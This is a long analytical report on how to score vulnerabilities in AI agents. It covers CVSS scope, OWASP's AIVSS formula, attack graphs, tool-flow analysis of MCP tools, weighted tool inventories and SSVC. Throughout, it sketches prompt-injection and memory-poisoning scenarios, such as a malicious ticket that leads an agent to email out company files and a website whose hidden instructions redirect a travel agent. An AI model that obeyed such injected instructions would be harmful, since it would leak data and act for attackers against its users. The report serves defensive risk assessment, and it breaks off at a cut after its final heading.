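| Where the High impacts fall | Score for A | Compared with B at 8.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Only on other systems | 6.5 | Lower |
| Only on the vulnerable system | 8.7 | Equal |
| On both | 9.4 | Higher |

The case for rescoring is weaker because a customer can rescore both flaws and still have them in the wrong order. Flaw A reaches 9.4 only if the customer records High harm both to the agent's own system and to others. If the agent itself suffers only a Low loss of integrity, the flaw scores 6.5 even when an attacker controls every connected system, and the customer would repair the report converter first. Even a danger to human life would raise the score to at most 8.3.

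The boundary is particularly hard to draw when the parts of an agent have different owners. One company may run the model, another may make the client and several more may supply the MCP servers, while the accounts belong to the customer. FIRST's test for a system of interest is a shared function and set of security policies, with no mention of ownership. The ticket agent has one function from the customer's point of view, but several sets of policies. The model's provider trains it to resist certain instructions, the client's maker decides which actions need approval, and each server's operator controls who can log in.

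Each owner could reasonably arrive at a different score for flaw A:

- The model's provider might treat the model service as the vulnerable system. The service only produces a bad answer, and the serious harm happens elsewhere, so the score is 6.5.
- The client's maker might include the command tool and the computer it runs on but leave out the cloud account. There is then High harm on both sides of the boundary, and the score is 9.4.
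- The customer might treat the whole installation as one system. All the harm is then internal, and the score is 8.7.

The User Guide's examples don't resolve this. In one example, a component such as an authentication manager serves systems in a different security domain, and FIRST counts harm to those systems as subsequent. A client that holds the logins for several servers is quite similar. But another example, of an application with existing access to shared resources, suggests the opposite, because the client already has a permitted route to each server.

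It may also be unclear who should publish the score. If a customer assembled the agent from separate parts, the job may fall to them, and they have no reason to publish anything.

CVSS partly addresses products that pass through several suppliers. It has a supplemental metric, Provider Urgency, for how quickly customers should act, and FIRST considers the last supplier before the customer best placed to assess it. That works when a library goes into an operating system that then goes into a product. But a customer may get an agent's model, client and servers from separate companies, in which case there is no last supplier.

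## The OWASP scoring system for agents (AIVSS)

A company that assembles its own agent has to score the agent's flaws itself, and no CVSS base metric covers the kind of agent involved. AIVSS, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System, adds ten questions about the agent and combines the answers with the CVSS base score into a new score from 0 to 10.

OWASP describes the current method in *AIVSS Scoring System For OWASP Agentic AI Core Security Risks v0.8* (2026), which was released on 19 March, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). Version 0.8 seems to be the latest. OWASP had planned to follow version 0.5, from 2025, with a version 1.0, but VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* still named 0.8 as the project's version in June 2026.

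OWASP argues for a new score using an example much like the ticket agent. A flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0 lets an attacker run commands on a database. OWASP calls the same flaw dangerous in a passive reporting tool and catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

### The ten factors

The assessor gives each factor 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
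|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in sandboxes or on non-critical tasks | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools such as cloud accounts |
| Language | Accepts only structured input | Uses ordinary language to look things up and answer questions | Ordinary language directly drives planning and tool use |
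| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Acts on broad information about its environment |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Results vary within strict limits | Results vary widely, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Logs explain every decision | Logs are patchy | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
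| Identity | One fixed account | Limited changes of role | Takes on roles freely or crosses between customers' systems |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in a complex group of agents |
| Self-modification | Cannot change itself | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The ten values add up to the factor sum, F, which runs from 0 to 10. Every factor has the same weight, although OWASP publishes a table showing which ones matter most for each type of risk.

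It isn't clear whether the factors describe the agent or the flaw. The scale defines 0 as "The agent does not possess this characteristic", which would give every flaw in one agent the same factor sum. But OWASP also calls the resulting uplift "Vulnerability-Specific" and tells assessors to assign the factors for each vulnerability. Its worked examples often treat the factors as describing the flaw, giving a factor 0 when the attack doesn't use it. One example fits neither reading, because the factors describe the deepfake system of an attacker who uses a faked identity to extort a chief executive. That system gets a full point for opacity because the deception is meant to go unnoticed.

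### The formula and two worked examples

The score is:

AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × ThM) × M

B is the CVSS 4.0 base score, and 10 − B is the gap between that score and the maximum of 10. The factor sum determines how much of that gap to add. ThM, the threat multiplier, is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if neither exists. M, the mitigation factor, is 1 for weak or missing protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong, tested protection. ThM defaults to 0.97 and M to 1. The assessor rounds the result to one decimal place.

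In OWASP's "tool misuse" example, an attacker types malicious instructions into an agent open to the internet. The agent then uses its powerful code-generation tools to infect the company's internal systems. The base score is 9.4 and the factor sum is 9.0, as only persistence and self-modification score below 1. The uplift is (10 − 9.4) × 0.90 × 0.97, or about 0.52, which brings the final score to 9.9.

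In the "memory manipulation" example, a disgruntled employee plants false material in the database that a public relations agent consults, and the agent leaks internal data. The attack is difficult and needs high privileges, so the base score is only 5.8. The factor sum of 7.5 gives an uplift of (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.06, for a final score of 8.9.

In the memory example, the full point OWASP gives the agent for self-modification is hard to justify. OWASP gives it because the agent draws on the poisoned database, but under the rubric, only agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code, get a full point. With 0 for that factor, the score would be 8.4.

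The mitigation factor can outweigh everything else. The part in brackets can't exceed 10, so strong protection limits the score to 6.7, below High, and partial protection limits it to 8.3, below Critical. With strong protection, the tool misuse example would drop from 9.9 to 6.6. That is well below its CVSS score of 9.4, even though OWASP calls the CVSS score a "baseline risk floor".

### When AIVSS changes the order of flaws

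Leaving mitigation aside, the formula can be rearranged:

10 − AIVSS = (10 − B) × (1 − F/10 × ThM)

AIVSS shrinks the gap between a flaw's CVSS score and 10 by a fraction that depends on the factors and the threat multiplier. If the factors describe the agent, that fraction is the same for all the agent's flaws that share a threat multiplier. Those flaws therefore keep their CVSS order, except that rounding can create ties. Using the same mitigation factor for all of them doesn't change the order either.

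The rescaling can greatly narrow the gap between scores. With a factor sum of 7.5 and the default multiplier, base scores of 5.3 and 8.7 become 8.7 and 9.6, so a gap of 3.4 points shrinks to 0.9. The procedure also makes no exception for a flaw with no impact, which CVSS scores 0. With the same settings, that flaw would get 7.3 and count as High.

Two flaws in the same agent can rank in the opposite order from their base scores if their threat multipliers differ. With a factor sum of 8, for example, a flaw with a base score of 6.0 that attackers are exploiting gets 9.2, while one with a base score of 8.0 and no known exploit gets 8.8. This order is sensible, but it comes from the exploit information, which CVSS can also include through its threat metric.

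The agent's design can change the order only if the factor sum differs between flaws or between deployments. A company with several agents therefore gets some benefit. A flaw with a base score of 6.9 in an agent with a factor sum of 8 scores 9.3, ahead of a flaw with a base score of 7.5 in a simpler agent with a factor sum of 3, which scores 8.2. The base scores alone would reverse that order, even though the first agent can do far more damage.

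### What a connected tool adds to the score

Moving the Tools factor from 0 to 1 adds (10 − B) × 0.1 × ThM to the score before mitigation, where B is the base score and ThM is the multiplier. With the default multiplier, this adds about 0.46 points to a base score of 5.3. It adds only 0.19 to the database flaw, which has a base score of 8.0, even though that agent was catastrophic in large part because it could email the data out.

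The ticket agent would often get less than this. A document store that the agent can only search leaves Tools at 0, the same as having no tools. Adding a mailbox with tight limits raises the factor to 0.5 and the score by only 0.23, even though a stranger can now steal company files. Once the factor reaches 1, further tools don't raise it.

Connecting tools may raise other factors too. In the earlier example, flaw A was a prompt injection flaw in the ticket agent and scored 5.3 when the agent had no other tools. Flaw B was in a separate report converter and scored 8.7. If the agent without extra tools gets 0.5 each for autonomy, language, context, non-determinism and opacity, and 0 for the rest, its factor sum is 2.5 and flaw A scores 6.4 under AIVSS.

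The company then connects an administrator's command tool and cloud account. Autonomy, tools and language might each rise to 1 and identity to 0.5, doubling the factor sum to 5.0. Flaw A would then score 7.6, still below 8.7, even though an attacker could control everything the administrator controls. The factor sum would have to reach 8.0 for flaw A to move ahead.

OWASP also advises against this comparison, because AIVSS scores are "not directly comparable to CVSS base scores". The converter isn't an agent, so it has only a CVSS score, but the same security team has to decide which of the two flaws to fix first.

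AIVSS does better if the company rescores the CVSS metrics as well. OWASP tells assessors to judge the impact on subsequent systems by everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools, delegated tasks and messages to other agents. Flaw A's CVSS score then rises to 9.4 and its AIVSS score to 9.7, with nearly all of the increase coming from CVSS. This instruction may be the most useful part of AIVSS for an agent with many connections, but following it means scoring one deployment, which is what the environmental metrics are for. OWASP was more explicit in version 0.5, where it said the environmental score should replace the base score in the formula.

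Following the instruction also counts the tools twice, in the subsequent-system metrics and again in the Tools factor. In the tool misuse example, the agent's connection to internal development systems is the reason for both the High impact on other systems and the full point for working with other agents. It is also part of the reason for the full point for tools.

The effect on the score is limited, because the factors can add less when the base score is higher. In the tool misuse example, the full point for tools adds only 0.06. The tools factor adds most when the base score is low, but then CVSS has usually recorded little harm through the tools, so little is counted twice.

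Counting a protection twice has a larger effect, and the procedure has no rule against it. If the company with the administrator's tools requires a person to approve every action, autonomy drops from 1 to 0 and flaw A's score falls from 7.6 to 7.1. If the assessor also treats the approval step as partial mitigation, the score falls to 5.9.

### Compression in OWASP's ten examples

OWASP scores one example for each of its ten categories of agent risk. All ten use the default threat multiplier and no mitigation.

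| Example | CVSS base score | Factor sum | AIVSS score | AIVSS band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | Critical |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | Critical |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | Critical |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | Critical |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | Critical |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | Critical |
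| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | Critical |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | High |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | High |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | High |

The base scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four severity bands, with three examples each in Critical, High and Medium and one in Low. The AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven examples in Critical and three in High. Some narrowing is reasonable, since the examples are meant to be serious risks. But seven of the ten have a factor sum of 7.5 or more, and at that level even a trivial flaw would be rated High.

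The factors barely change the ranking in OWASP's own examples, although OWASP says they "can significantly reshuffle the rank order" of flaws. Only one of the 45 possible pairs changes places, with cascading failures moving ahead of identity impersonation by 0.1. Orchestration exploitation and tool misuse have the same base score but end up 0.1 apart, while access control violation and supply chain end up tied.

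In a December 2025 survey, the project's contributors ranked access control violation as the most severe of the ten risks, followed closely by critical systems interaction and goal manipulation. Goal manipulation is last in the table. Cascading failures ranked low in the survey but is fifth in the table. OWASP describes the survey as an "external validation signal", but it does little to validate these scores. However, each score is for a single scenario, and the one for goal manipulation is mild, with an assistant that gradually starts giving inaccurate answers.

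That scenario is also OWASP's clearest case of an agent making a minor flaw serious, but its base score of 2.1 looks wrong. The vector sets User Interaction to Active because "the attacker must engage in a dialogue", although CVSS counts only interaction by people other than the attacker. With User Interaction set to None, the lookup table gives a base score of 6.3, which is already Medium before any adjustment for the agent, and the AIVSS score would be 8.6.

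The tool misuse example has the same problem. In version 0.5, OWASP explained the Active value by saying that the attacker must submit the malicious prompt. With None, the base score would be 10.0, leaving no room for an uplift.

### Arithmetic on ordinal scores

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores, like CVSS scores, are ordinal, meaning they give only an order. It tells users not to average scores across flaws and to treat flaws in the same severity band as equal. For example, a flaw scored 9.7 should not take priority over one scored 9.4, because both are Critical.

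The formula does the kind of arithmetic this warning rules out. It subtracts a CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the difference by a sum of ratings. It also gives the same weight to a change from no tools to limited tools, a change from limited tools to powerful ones, and a half-point change on any other factor.

This can affect the order. Cascading failures overtakes identity impersonation in AIVSS only because their base scores, 7.1 and 7.4, are so close. If impersonation had a CVSS score of 7.7, the CVSS order would be the same, but the two would tie at 9.4 in AIVSS, with impersonation slightly ahead before rounding. A difference of 0.3 is within the half-point accuracy that CERT/CC attributes to CVSS scores. The only reversal in the ten examples may therefore reflect the spacing of the CVSS scale more than any difference between the two risks.

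Using only the severity bands avoids false precision, but seven of the ten examples then rank equally. It also makes the boundaries between bands matter more. Memory manipulation is High at 8.9, and another half point on any factor would raise it to 9.1, which is Critical. Two careful assessors could easily differ by half a point on whether an agent's logs are patchy or useless.

### The earlier averaging formula

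Version 0.5 used almost the same factors, with goal-driven planning in place of language, but a different formula:

AIVSS = (B + F)/2 × ThM

OWASP chose a plain average because it considered the flaw and the agent equally important. An average can be lower than the base score. In version 0.5, eight of the same ten examples scored below their base scores, one stayed the same and only goal manipulation scored higher.

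In the supply chain example, an attacker slips malicious code into a library that agents use and takes complete control of the computer when the agent starts. The CVSS base score is 9.3. The agent's abilities add little to this attack, so the factor sum is 1.0 and the AIVSS score is 5.0. OWASP wrote that the low factor sum "correctly moderates the very high CVSS score". A company using the AIVSS score would treat the loss of a whole computer as a Medium problem because the attack was conventional.

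Version 0.8 fixes this, because without mitigation the score can never fall below the CVSS score. The supply chain example now scores 9.7. Its factor sum also rose from 1.0 to 6.5, although the scenario is essentially the same. The new formula accounts for most of the change in score, since it would give 9.4 even with the old factor sum.

The average had some advantages over version 0.8. Its scores for the ten examples ran from 3.0 to 8.7, about twice the spread, and a full point for tools added 0.49 to the final score whatever the base score. The factors could also change the order of flaws much more. It is hard to tell how far that improved the order, because OWASP describes the factor values as "adjusted to align with the specified risk ranking".

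The averaging formula is still in use. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) applied it in *Beyond the Mandate*, which appeared in August, five months after version 0.8. They used it to score 48 threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf with signed records of what the user approved. They considered five types of deployment and scored each threat separately for every type it applied to. Eight threats reached High in at least one deployment type.

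Aviv and colleagues also settled that a factor counts only if it plays a part in the attack, so a threat gets points for non-determinism only when a decision by the model helps the attack succeed. This makes the factor sums differ between threats. If the sums were all the same, AIVSS would only rescale CVSS.

One threat, in which someone reuses a signed authorisation to pay again, has a base score of 8.9. Its AIVSS score is 6.3 where a single agent does the shopping and 6.7 where several agents could use the same authorisation at once. The score differs between the two deployments, but averaging also lowers the flaw from the top of the High band to Medium in both.

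There is a more confusing mismatch in the Bawbel Security Research Team's *Agentic Vulnerability Enumeration (AVE) Records* (2026), a database that gives an AIVSS score to each of 45 types of attack on agent software. The page names version 0.8 as its standard but shows the averaging formula with a mitigation factor added. Its factor list also replaces version 0.8's context and opacity with data access and external dependencies.

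The choice of formula makes a large difference to the same inputs:

| Source and example | Base score | Factor sum | Averaging formula | Version 0.8 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP v0.5, supply chain | 9.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| Aviv and colleagues, reused authorisation, one agent | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| Aviv and colleagues, reused authorisation, several agents | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
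| Aviv and colleagues, poisoned shopping information | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 9.4 |
| AVE, sample record | 8.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 9.6 |

The version 0.8 formula would rate all five Critical, while the average rates none of them Critical. Most of the differences between the payment threats' scores also disappear, including the difference between the two deployments.

Of the 45 records in the AVE list, none is Critical, 40 are Medium and only four score 7.0 or more. The page omits most of the inputs to these averaged scores, but we can still calculate a minimum score for each record under version 0.8. If the threat multiplier is 1, as in the sample record, and there is no mitigation, a record with an averaged score of S would score at least 10 − (10 − S)²/10. An average of 4.7, for example, would become at least 7.2. On those assumptions, at least 36 of the 45 records would be High or Critical under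 version 0.8.

An AVE score and a score from OWASP's own calculation would show the same version number. AVE records list their inputs, so a customer could recalculate the score, but would first have to notice that the formulas differ.

### How OWASP advises using the score

OWASP presents the score as only part of the assessment. If the uplift is large compared with the base score, the company should identify which factors caused it and constrain the agent, for example by restricting its tools, shortening its memory or adding human oversight. In the goal manipulation example, limiting memory to a single session and having a person approve every action would lower the factor sum by one point and the score from 7.1 (High) to 6.3 (Medium).

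This is good advice for prompt injection, because no patch makes a model reliably ignore instructions from untrusted sources. But OWASP goes too far when it adds that patching alone "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk", because an attacker can't exploit a flaw that a patch has removed, however powerful the agent is. The claim is true of the formula, which would still give 6.3 in the same example if the base score fell to 0.

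For severe flaws, constraining the agent lowers the score only slightly. Reducing every factor in the tool misuse example to 0 would lower the score only from 9.9 to 9.4. The assessor would have to rescore the CVSS metrics or claim a mitigation discount to show that the agent had become safer.

In its guidance, OWASP also wants companies to reassess an agent when they add tools, models or connections, and to consider how combinations create risks that are not visible in the separate parts. The formula has no term for combinations, so the assessor has to judge those risks. OWASP is also working on a decision-tree method to use alongside the severity bands.

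The constants may change. OWASP calls the 0.67 for strong mitigation "a provisional anchor", which the designers chose by agreement, and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their protections work. Raising it to 0.70 would make the highest possible score for a strongly protected agent 7.0, and some flaws that now can't rise above Medium would become High.

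## Scoring the whole deployment instead of the single flaw

AIVSS still scores one flaw at a time and adds an amount for the agent around it. Several other methods use a description of the whole deployment, including its connected systems and permissions, to work out what an attacker could reach, so connecting a mailbox to the agent can change the result.

### Attack graphs in network security

An attack graph maps the moves open to an attacker. In its simplest form, each node is something the attacker has gained, such as an ordinary login on a server. Each edge is a move to another node, made either by exploiting a flaw or by using a connection the network allows. A route from the outside to something valuable is called an attack path.

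Early programs listed every possible state of a network, which became impractical as networks grew. Later ones assume that attackers never lose access they have gained, which keeps the graph much smaller. MulVAL, an open-source program of this kind, takes a list of which machines can connect, what they run and which flaws they have. It then applies general rules. One rule is that an attacker who can reach a program with a remotely exploitable flaw can take over that program.

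The graph shows only what is possible, so *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) adds a probability to each exploit. The probability comes from Access Complexity, a CVSS version 2 metric, with 0.2 for High, 0.6 for Medium and 0.9 for Low. In one example, an attacker on the internet can reach a web server, and only the web server can reach a database. The web server's flaw gets 0.2 and the database's flaw gets 0.6, so the attacker has a 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 chance of taking over the database.

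The database flaw has a CVSS score of 8.5 and the web server flaw 7.6. A team that sorts by score would fix the database first, but fixing the web server would protect both machines from this attacker.

Most networks offer more than one route. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015), in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, use an example in which an outsider tries to take full control of the second of two servers. The probabilities come from CVSS base scores:

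- A file-transfer flaw on both servers (0.8) lets an attacker add a machine to a server's list of trusted machines.
- A trusted machine can log in through the remote shell without a password (0.9).
- A flaw in the first server's secure-shell service (0.1) gives the attacker another way in.
- A flaw on the second server (0.1) turns an ordinary login into full control.

The probabilities of successive steps multiply. If either of two routes would do, the chance of success is one minus the chance that both fail. An attacker can log in to the second server from outside or from the first server, so the probability of an ordinary login there is:

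1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.80) × (1 − 0.9 × 0.60) ≈ 0.87

| What the attacker gains | Probability |
|---|---|
| First server trusts the attacker's machine | 0.80 |
| Ordinary login on the first server | 0.75 |
| Second server trusts the first server | 0.60 |
| Second server trusts the attacker's machine | 0.80 |
| Ordinary login on the second server | 0.87 |
| Full control of the second server | 0.087 |

Both servers have the same file-transfer flaw, with the same score. Fixing it on the first server only lowers the chance that an attacker gains full control of the second from 0.087 to 0.074. Fixing it on the second server lowers that chance to zero, because both routes depend on the flaw there. The base score can't reflect this difference, which depends on where each server is in the network.

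The probabilities are the weakest part of the method. Muñoz-González and colleagues say that CVSS scores estimate a flaw's impact rather than the chance that someone will exploit it, and that researchers use them because they have nothing better. They prefer the exploitability part of the score. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) uses only the number that the complexity metric contributes to a version 2 or version 3 score. Version 4.0 takes its scores from a lookup table and has no such numbers, so this conversion no longer works directly.

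Some conclusions may hold even if the probabilities are rough. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) models the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid. The researchers ran the model once with exploitability values from CVSS version 2 and once with those from a newer scoring system, and the same three machines had the highest potential impact both times. They attribute this partly to how close those machines were to the attacker's starting point. But the study covers one network with an assumed layout, and the model treats every network link as certain to work because the researchers had no realistic data.

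### Attack graphs for agents

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts MulVAL to applications where several agents work together. The user describes which agents pass information to each other, which contact outside services, which model each runs on and which protections are missing. The program combines this description with a database of known attacks on particular models and draws the possible attack paths.

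One test application plans holidays. Its first agent extracts the destination from a request, the second researches it online and the third writes the itinerary. In the attack, the request includes a link to a malicious website. The first agent passes the link on, the second reads hidden instructions on the site, and the third writes an itinerary for a place the attacker chose. The graph shows this as three steps, each dependent on the one before.

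Gandhi and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying success rates from published attacks along each path. This suits prompt injection better than a CVSS metric does, because Attack Complexity does not measure how many attempts an attack needs. The database has a separate entry for each model version, which also makes sense because models differed widely in the tests by Zhao and colleagues.

The database had only 44 records when the paper came out, drawn from three papers and the researchers' own experiments. The rules add an attack step only if the database lists a weakness in the agent's model, so an agent running on a new model with no records would appear safe.

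The tests also provide little evidence about whether the method can find unfamiliar attacks, because Gandhi and colleagues wrote rules for the attacks they had designed, and the program then reproduced those attacks. They leave larger applications to future work.

The method is also less sensitive to tools than it appears. It can list each agent's tools, but none of the rules for the two test applications uses that list. They check for a connection to the internet or a mail server instead. If a company gave an agent access to its payroll records, the graph would not change until the company added a new rule.

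A protection can also block a path without anyone removing a tool. *AgentLens* (November 2026) marks the known weaknesses of each part of an agent and treats built-in protections as limits on which paths can work. In its example, a coding assistant uses one model to plan changes and another to edit the files. One setting turns off the check on the first model's output, so a bad plan can reach the editor. Finding such a setting requires reading the agent's code, which customers of a commercial product often can't do.

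When a company connects a new tool, it has to update the facts and run the program again. Running the program usually takes less effort than finding out what the tool connects to, which account it uses and which protections apply. A tool that does something new also needs new rules.

### Tracing data between tools

A tool-flow analysis needs less information than a full attack graph. The analyst labels each tool as able to do one or more of three things: bring in untrusted text, read private data, or send data out. A program then looks for paths that join all three.

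The ticket reader gets two labels, because a ticket may contain a stranger's instructions and other customers' tickets contain private data. The document store holds private data. The email tool, if it can only send messages, is a way out. That gives two paths by which data can leave the company:

- A malicious ticket makes the agent read other customers' tickets and email them out.
- A malicious ticket makes the agent search the document store and email company files out.

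| Tool removed | Other customers' tickets | Company files |
|---|---|---|
| None | Exposed | Exposed |
| Document store | Exposed | Protected |
| Email | Protected | Protected |
| Ticket reader | Protected | Protected |

Removing email is the best single change. Removing the ticket reader would also work, but then the agent couldn't do its job. If the company needs the agent to send email, it could limit the recipients to staff addresses. Limiting them to the address on the ticket wouldn't help, because the attacker filed the ticket.

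Neither path covers harm from the summaries themselves. An analyst who worries that a summary could show confidential text to the wrong employee should label the summary as another way out. Removing email would then no longer close every path.

Zhao and colleagues describe a command tool that can fetch web pages, read local files and upload data. If the agent also had the administrator's command tool, and that tool could do the same things, an attacker wouldn't need the mailbox, and the company would have to remove or restrict both tools.

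Zhao and colleagues used a language model to assign these labels in their census of MCP tools. The model assigned 98.0% of the labels that human reviewers considered correct, but 14.5% of the labels it assigned were wrong. The three reviewers agreed with each other fairly well (0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Based on their descriptions alone, 5,666 tools could supply a step in an attack. The researchers confirmed 1,062 of these by running them, but they couldn't test every server, so the rest aren't necessarily harmless. A company would be wise to keep an untested tool labeled as a possible attack step until it has checked the tool.

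The work averaged about 21 minutes per server, including 9 minutes of human checking. That seems manageable for a company that adds a few servers a month. Servers that change their tools without notice are harder to keep up with, because each new or altered tool needs a label before the paths are reliable.

The labels also have to stay attached to the right server. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) report in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* that MCP has no standard way to tie a tool cryptographically to the server that provides it. If a malicious server offers a payment tool with the same name as the bank's, the client may call the wrong one, and an analysis that identifies tools only by name would miss that risk.

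A path shows that an attack is possible, but not how likely it is to work. That likelihood varied widely between the combinations that Zhao and colleagues tested. A company could test its own model on the paths it finds, but would have to repeat the tests whenever the model changed.

Other methods follow the data itself. *Unsafe by Flow* traces data through the code of a single MCP server. It has to check whether an attacker could control each input, because treating every input as dangerous would produce too many false alarms. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) runs a tool and checks whether recognisable pieces of outside or private data appear in its output. The paper notes that finding nothing doesn't prove there is no leak. A model that summarised a secret in its own words could probably get past this check.

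*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes an inventory that could supply these methods with data. It records an agent's code, model and tools, along with runtime events such as the agent receiving outside text. Whether a path is acceptable then depends on the permissions and limits the company has recorded for the agent. If someone forgot to record a connection, the agent would still look safer than it is.

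### Weighted tool inventories

Another approach gives each tool a weight and adds the weights up. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a version for banks, which already keep inventories of their financial models. The weight depends on what a tool can do:

| Type of tool | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 |
| Reads data from an outside service | 1.0 |
| Makes changes that someone can reverse | 2.5 |
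| Makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer | 5.0 |

The business rates the harm the agent could do from 1 to 10 (impact, I) and its freedom to act without human review from 1 to 5 (autonomy, A). The total tool weight, T, can't exceed 20. The score is:

R = 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × T

The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in Tier 1, the riskiest. Those that score at least 15.2 but less than 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3.

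The limit on T keeps many harmless tools from adding up to a high score. One agent in the paper's imaginary bank indexes documents with 60 read-only tools and has an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. If the bank added the tool weights to impact times autonomy without a limit, the indexer would score 2 + 30 = 32. It would rank eighth of 17 agents, ahead of the agent that values collateral, which would score 29. With the limit, the indexer scores 9.2 and drops to eleventh, while the collateral agent scores 15.8.

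Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that tools alone can't lift an agent out of Tier 3 if its impact and autonomy add almost nothing to its score. This is narrower than their claim that the score is "provably immune to tool-count inflation". An agent with an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 3 scores 9.0 without tools, but forty read-only tools would raise its score to 17.0 and move it into Tier 2.

The limit also hides differences. Forty tools that read internal data have the same total weight, 20, as four tools that can make wire transfers. The bank has to express the difference through the impact rating.

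The ticket agent has the same problem. Suppose it has an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 5. With only the ticket reader, it scores 6.2. Connecting the document store and an email tool raises the score to 8.4, with the email tool counted as irreversible because nobody can recall a sent message. The agent stays in Tier 3 even though a stranger can now steal company files. If someone notices this and raises the impact to 8, the score becomes 26.4, near the top of Tier 2.

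Nearly all of the increase depends on a person having already worked out what the tools can do together, and the weights don't help with that analysis. Disconnecting the document store stops the theft of company files but lowers the score by only 0.2. The ticket reader also gets the lowest weight because it reads internal data, even though strangers write the tickets.

The inventory should, in principle, take little work to update. Narayanan and Nagaraj want a program to scan the agents' configuration files regularly and whenever someone changes them. This would catch a newly connected server, but it could miss a new tool on a server that was already connected. The impact rating takes longer to update because the business owner has to set it and the chief risk officer has to approve it.

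### Separating a weakness from its exposure

Anbiaee and colleagues compare MCP with three other protocols that agents use to communicate. Their criteria for likelihood have two parts. Intrinsic exploitability covers design weaknesses, such as login tokens that never expire. Environmental exposure covers how open a deployment is to attackers and how well its owner monitors it.

This division would suit an agent whose flaws stay the same while its surroundings change. The maker of an MCP server could rate exploitability once, and each customer could rate its own exposure. The ticket agent's prompt injection flaw would be equally exploitable everywhere, but more exposed at a company that accepts tickets from strangers than at one that accepts them only from staff.

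In the published ratings, however, the researchers used their judgement to combine the two parts into a single likelihood rating of 1 to 3, which they multiplied by an impact rating on the same scale. The paper gives no rule for cases where the two parts conflict. Suppose a locked-down system has a serious design flaw, and a successful attack would do great harm. An analyst who gives more weight to the design might rate likelihood at 3, for a product of 9 and a High risk. One who gives more weight to the system being locked down might choose 1, for a product of 3 and a Medium risk.

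The ratings also assume standard deployment conditions, much as a CVSS base score does. They are based on the protocols' specifications and design documents because the researchers had few public deployments to study. They are useful for comparing the designs of two protocols, but a company can learn little from them about its own agent. Even a separate exposure rating would leave out much of what a new tool changes, because the files the agent can reach affect the impact rating instead.

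### Decision trees

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces an action instead of a number. CERT/CC introduced it in 2019 as an alternative to sorting flaws by CVSS score, and CISA later made its own version. An analyst using CISA's version answers four questions:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting the flaw? | No evidence, public proof of concept, active attacks |
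| Can an attacker automate the attack? | No, yes |
| How much control does the attacker gain over the vulnerable system? | Partial, total |
| How much would an attack harm the organisation's mission or people's well-being? | Low, medium, high |

The answers lead to one of four outcomes. Track and Track* mean the organisation can fix the flaw on its normal schedule, though Track* calls for closer monitoring. Attend means fixing it sooner, and Act means fixing it as soon as possible. The tree lists an outcome for each of the 36 combinations of answers, so it avoids the arithmetic on ordinal ratings that makes AIVSS scores hard to interpret.

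Connected tools can affect the answer to the last question. Suppose a working attack on the ticket agent is public and an attacker can automate it. If the agent only writes summaries of little importance, the harm is low and the outcome is Track. If the agent can leak files the company depends on, the harm is high and the outcome is Attend. Both outcomes stay the same whether the attacker has partial or total control of the agent itself.

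CISA's 2026 directive on federal deadlines leaves out the question about harm to the mission, so connecting a document store to an already exposed agent wouldn't change the deadline.

SSVC takes fairly little work to keep up to date. When a company connects a tool, it mainly has to reconsider how much harm a flaw could do, and many new tools won't change that level. But the analyst still has to know what the agent can reach, because the decision tree doesn't search for paths. If the analyst overlooks a mailbox the agent can reach, the outcome won't reflect it.

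SSVC's four outcomes also leave many ties, so a team with 200 flaws marked Attend still has to decide where to start. Ties may matter less here than in a numerical score, because SSVC is meant for deciding how urgently to act rather than for ranking every flaw.

To be useful, OWASP's planned decision tree for agents would probably need a question about whether untrusted text could cause serious harm through the connected tools. A tool-flow analysis could answer that question. The tree would also need outcomes other than patching, such as disconnecting a tool or requiring approval before the agent uses it.

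### Local accuracy and comparison between organisations

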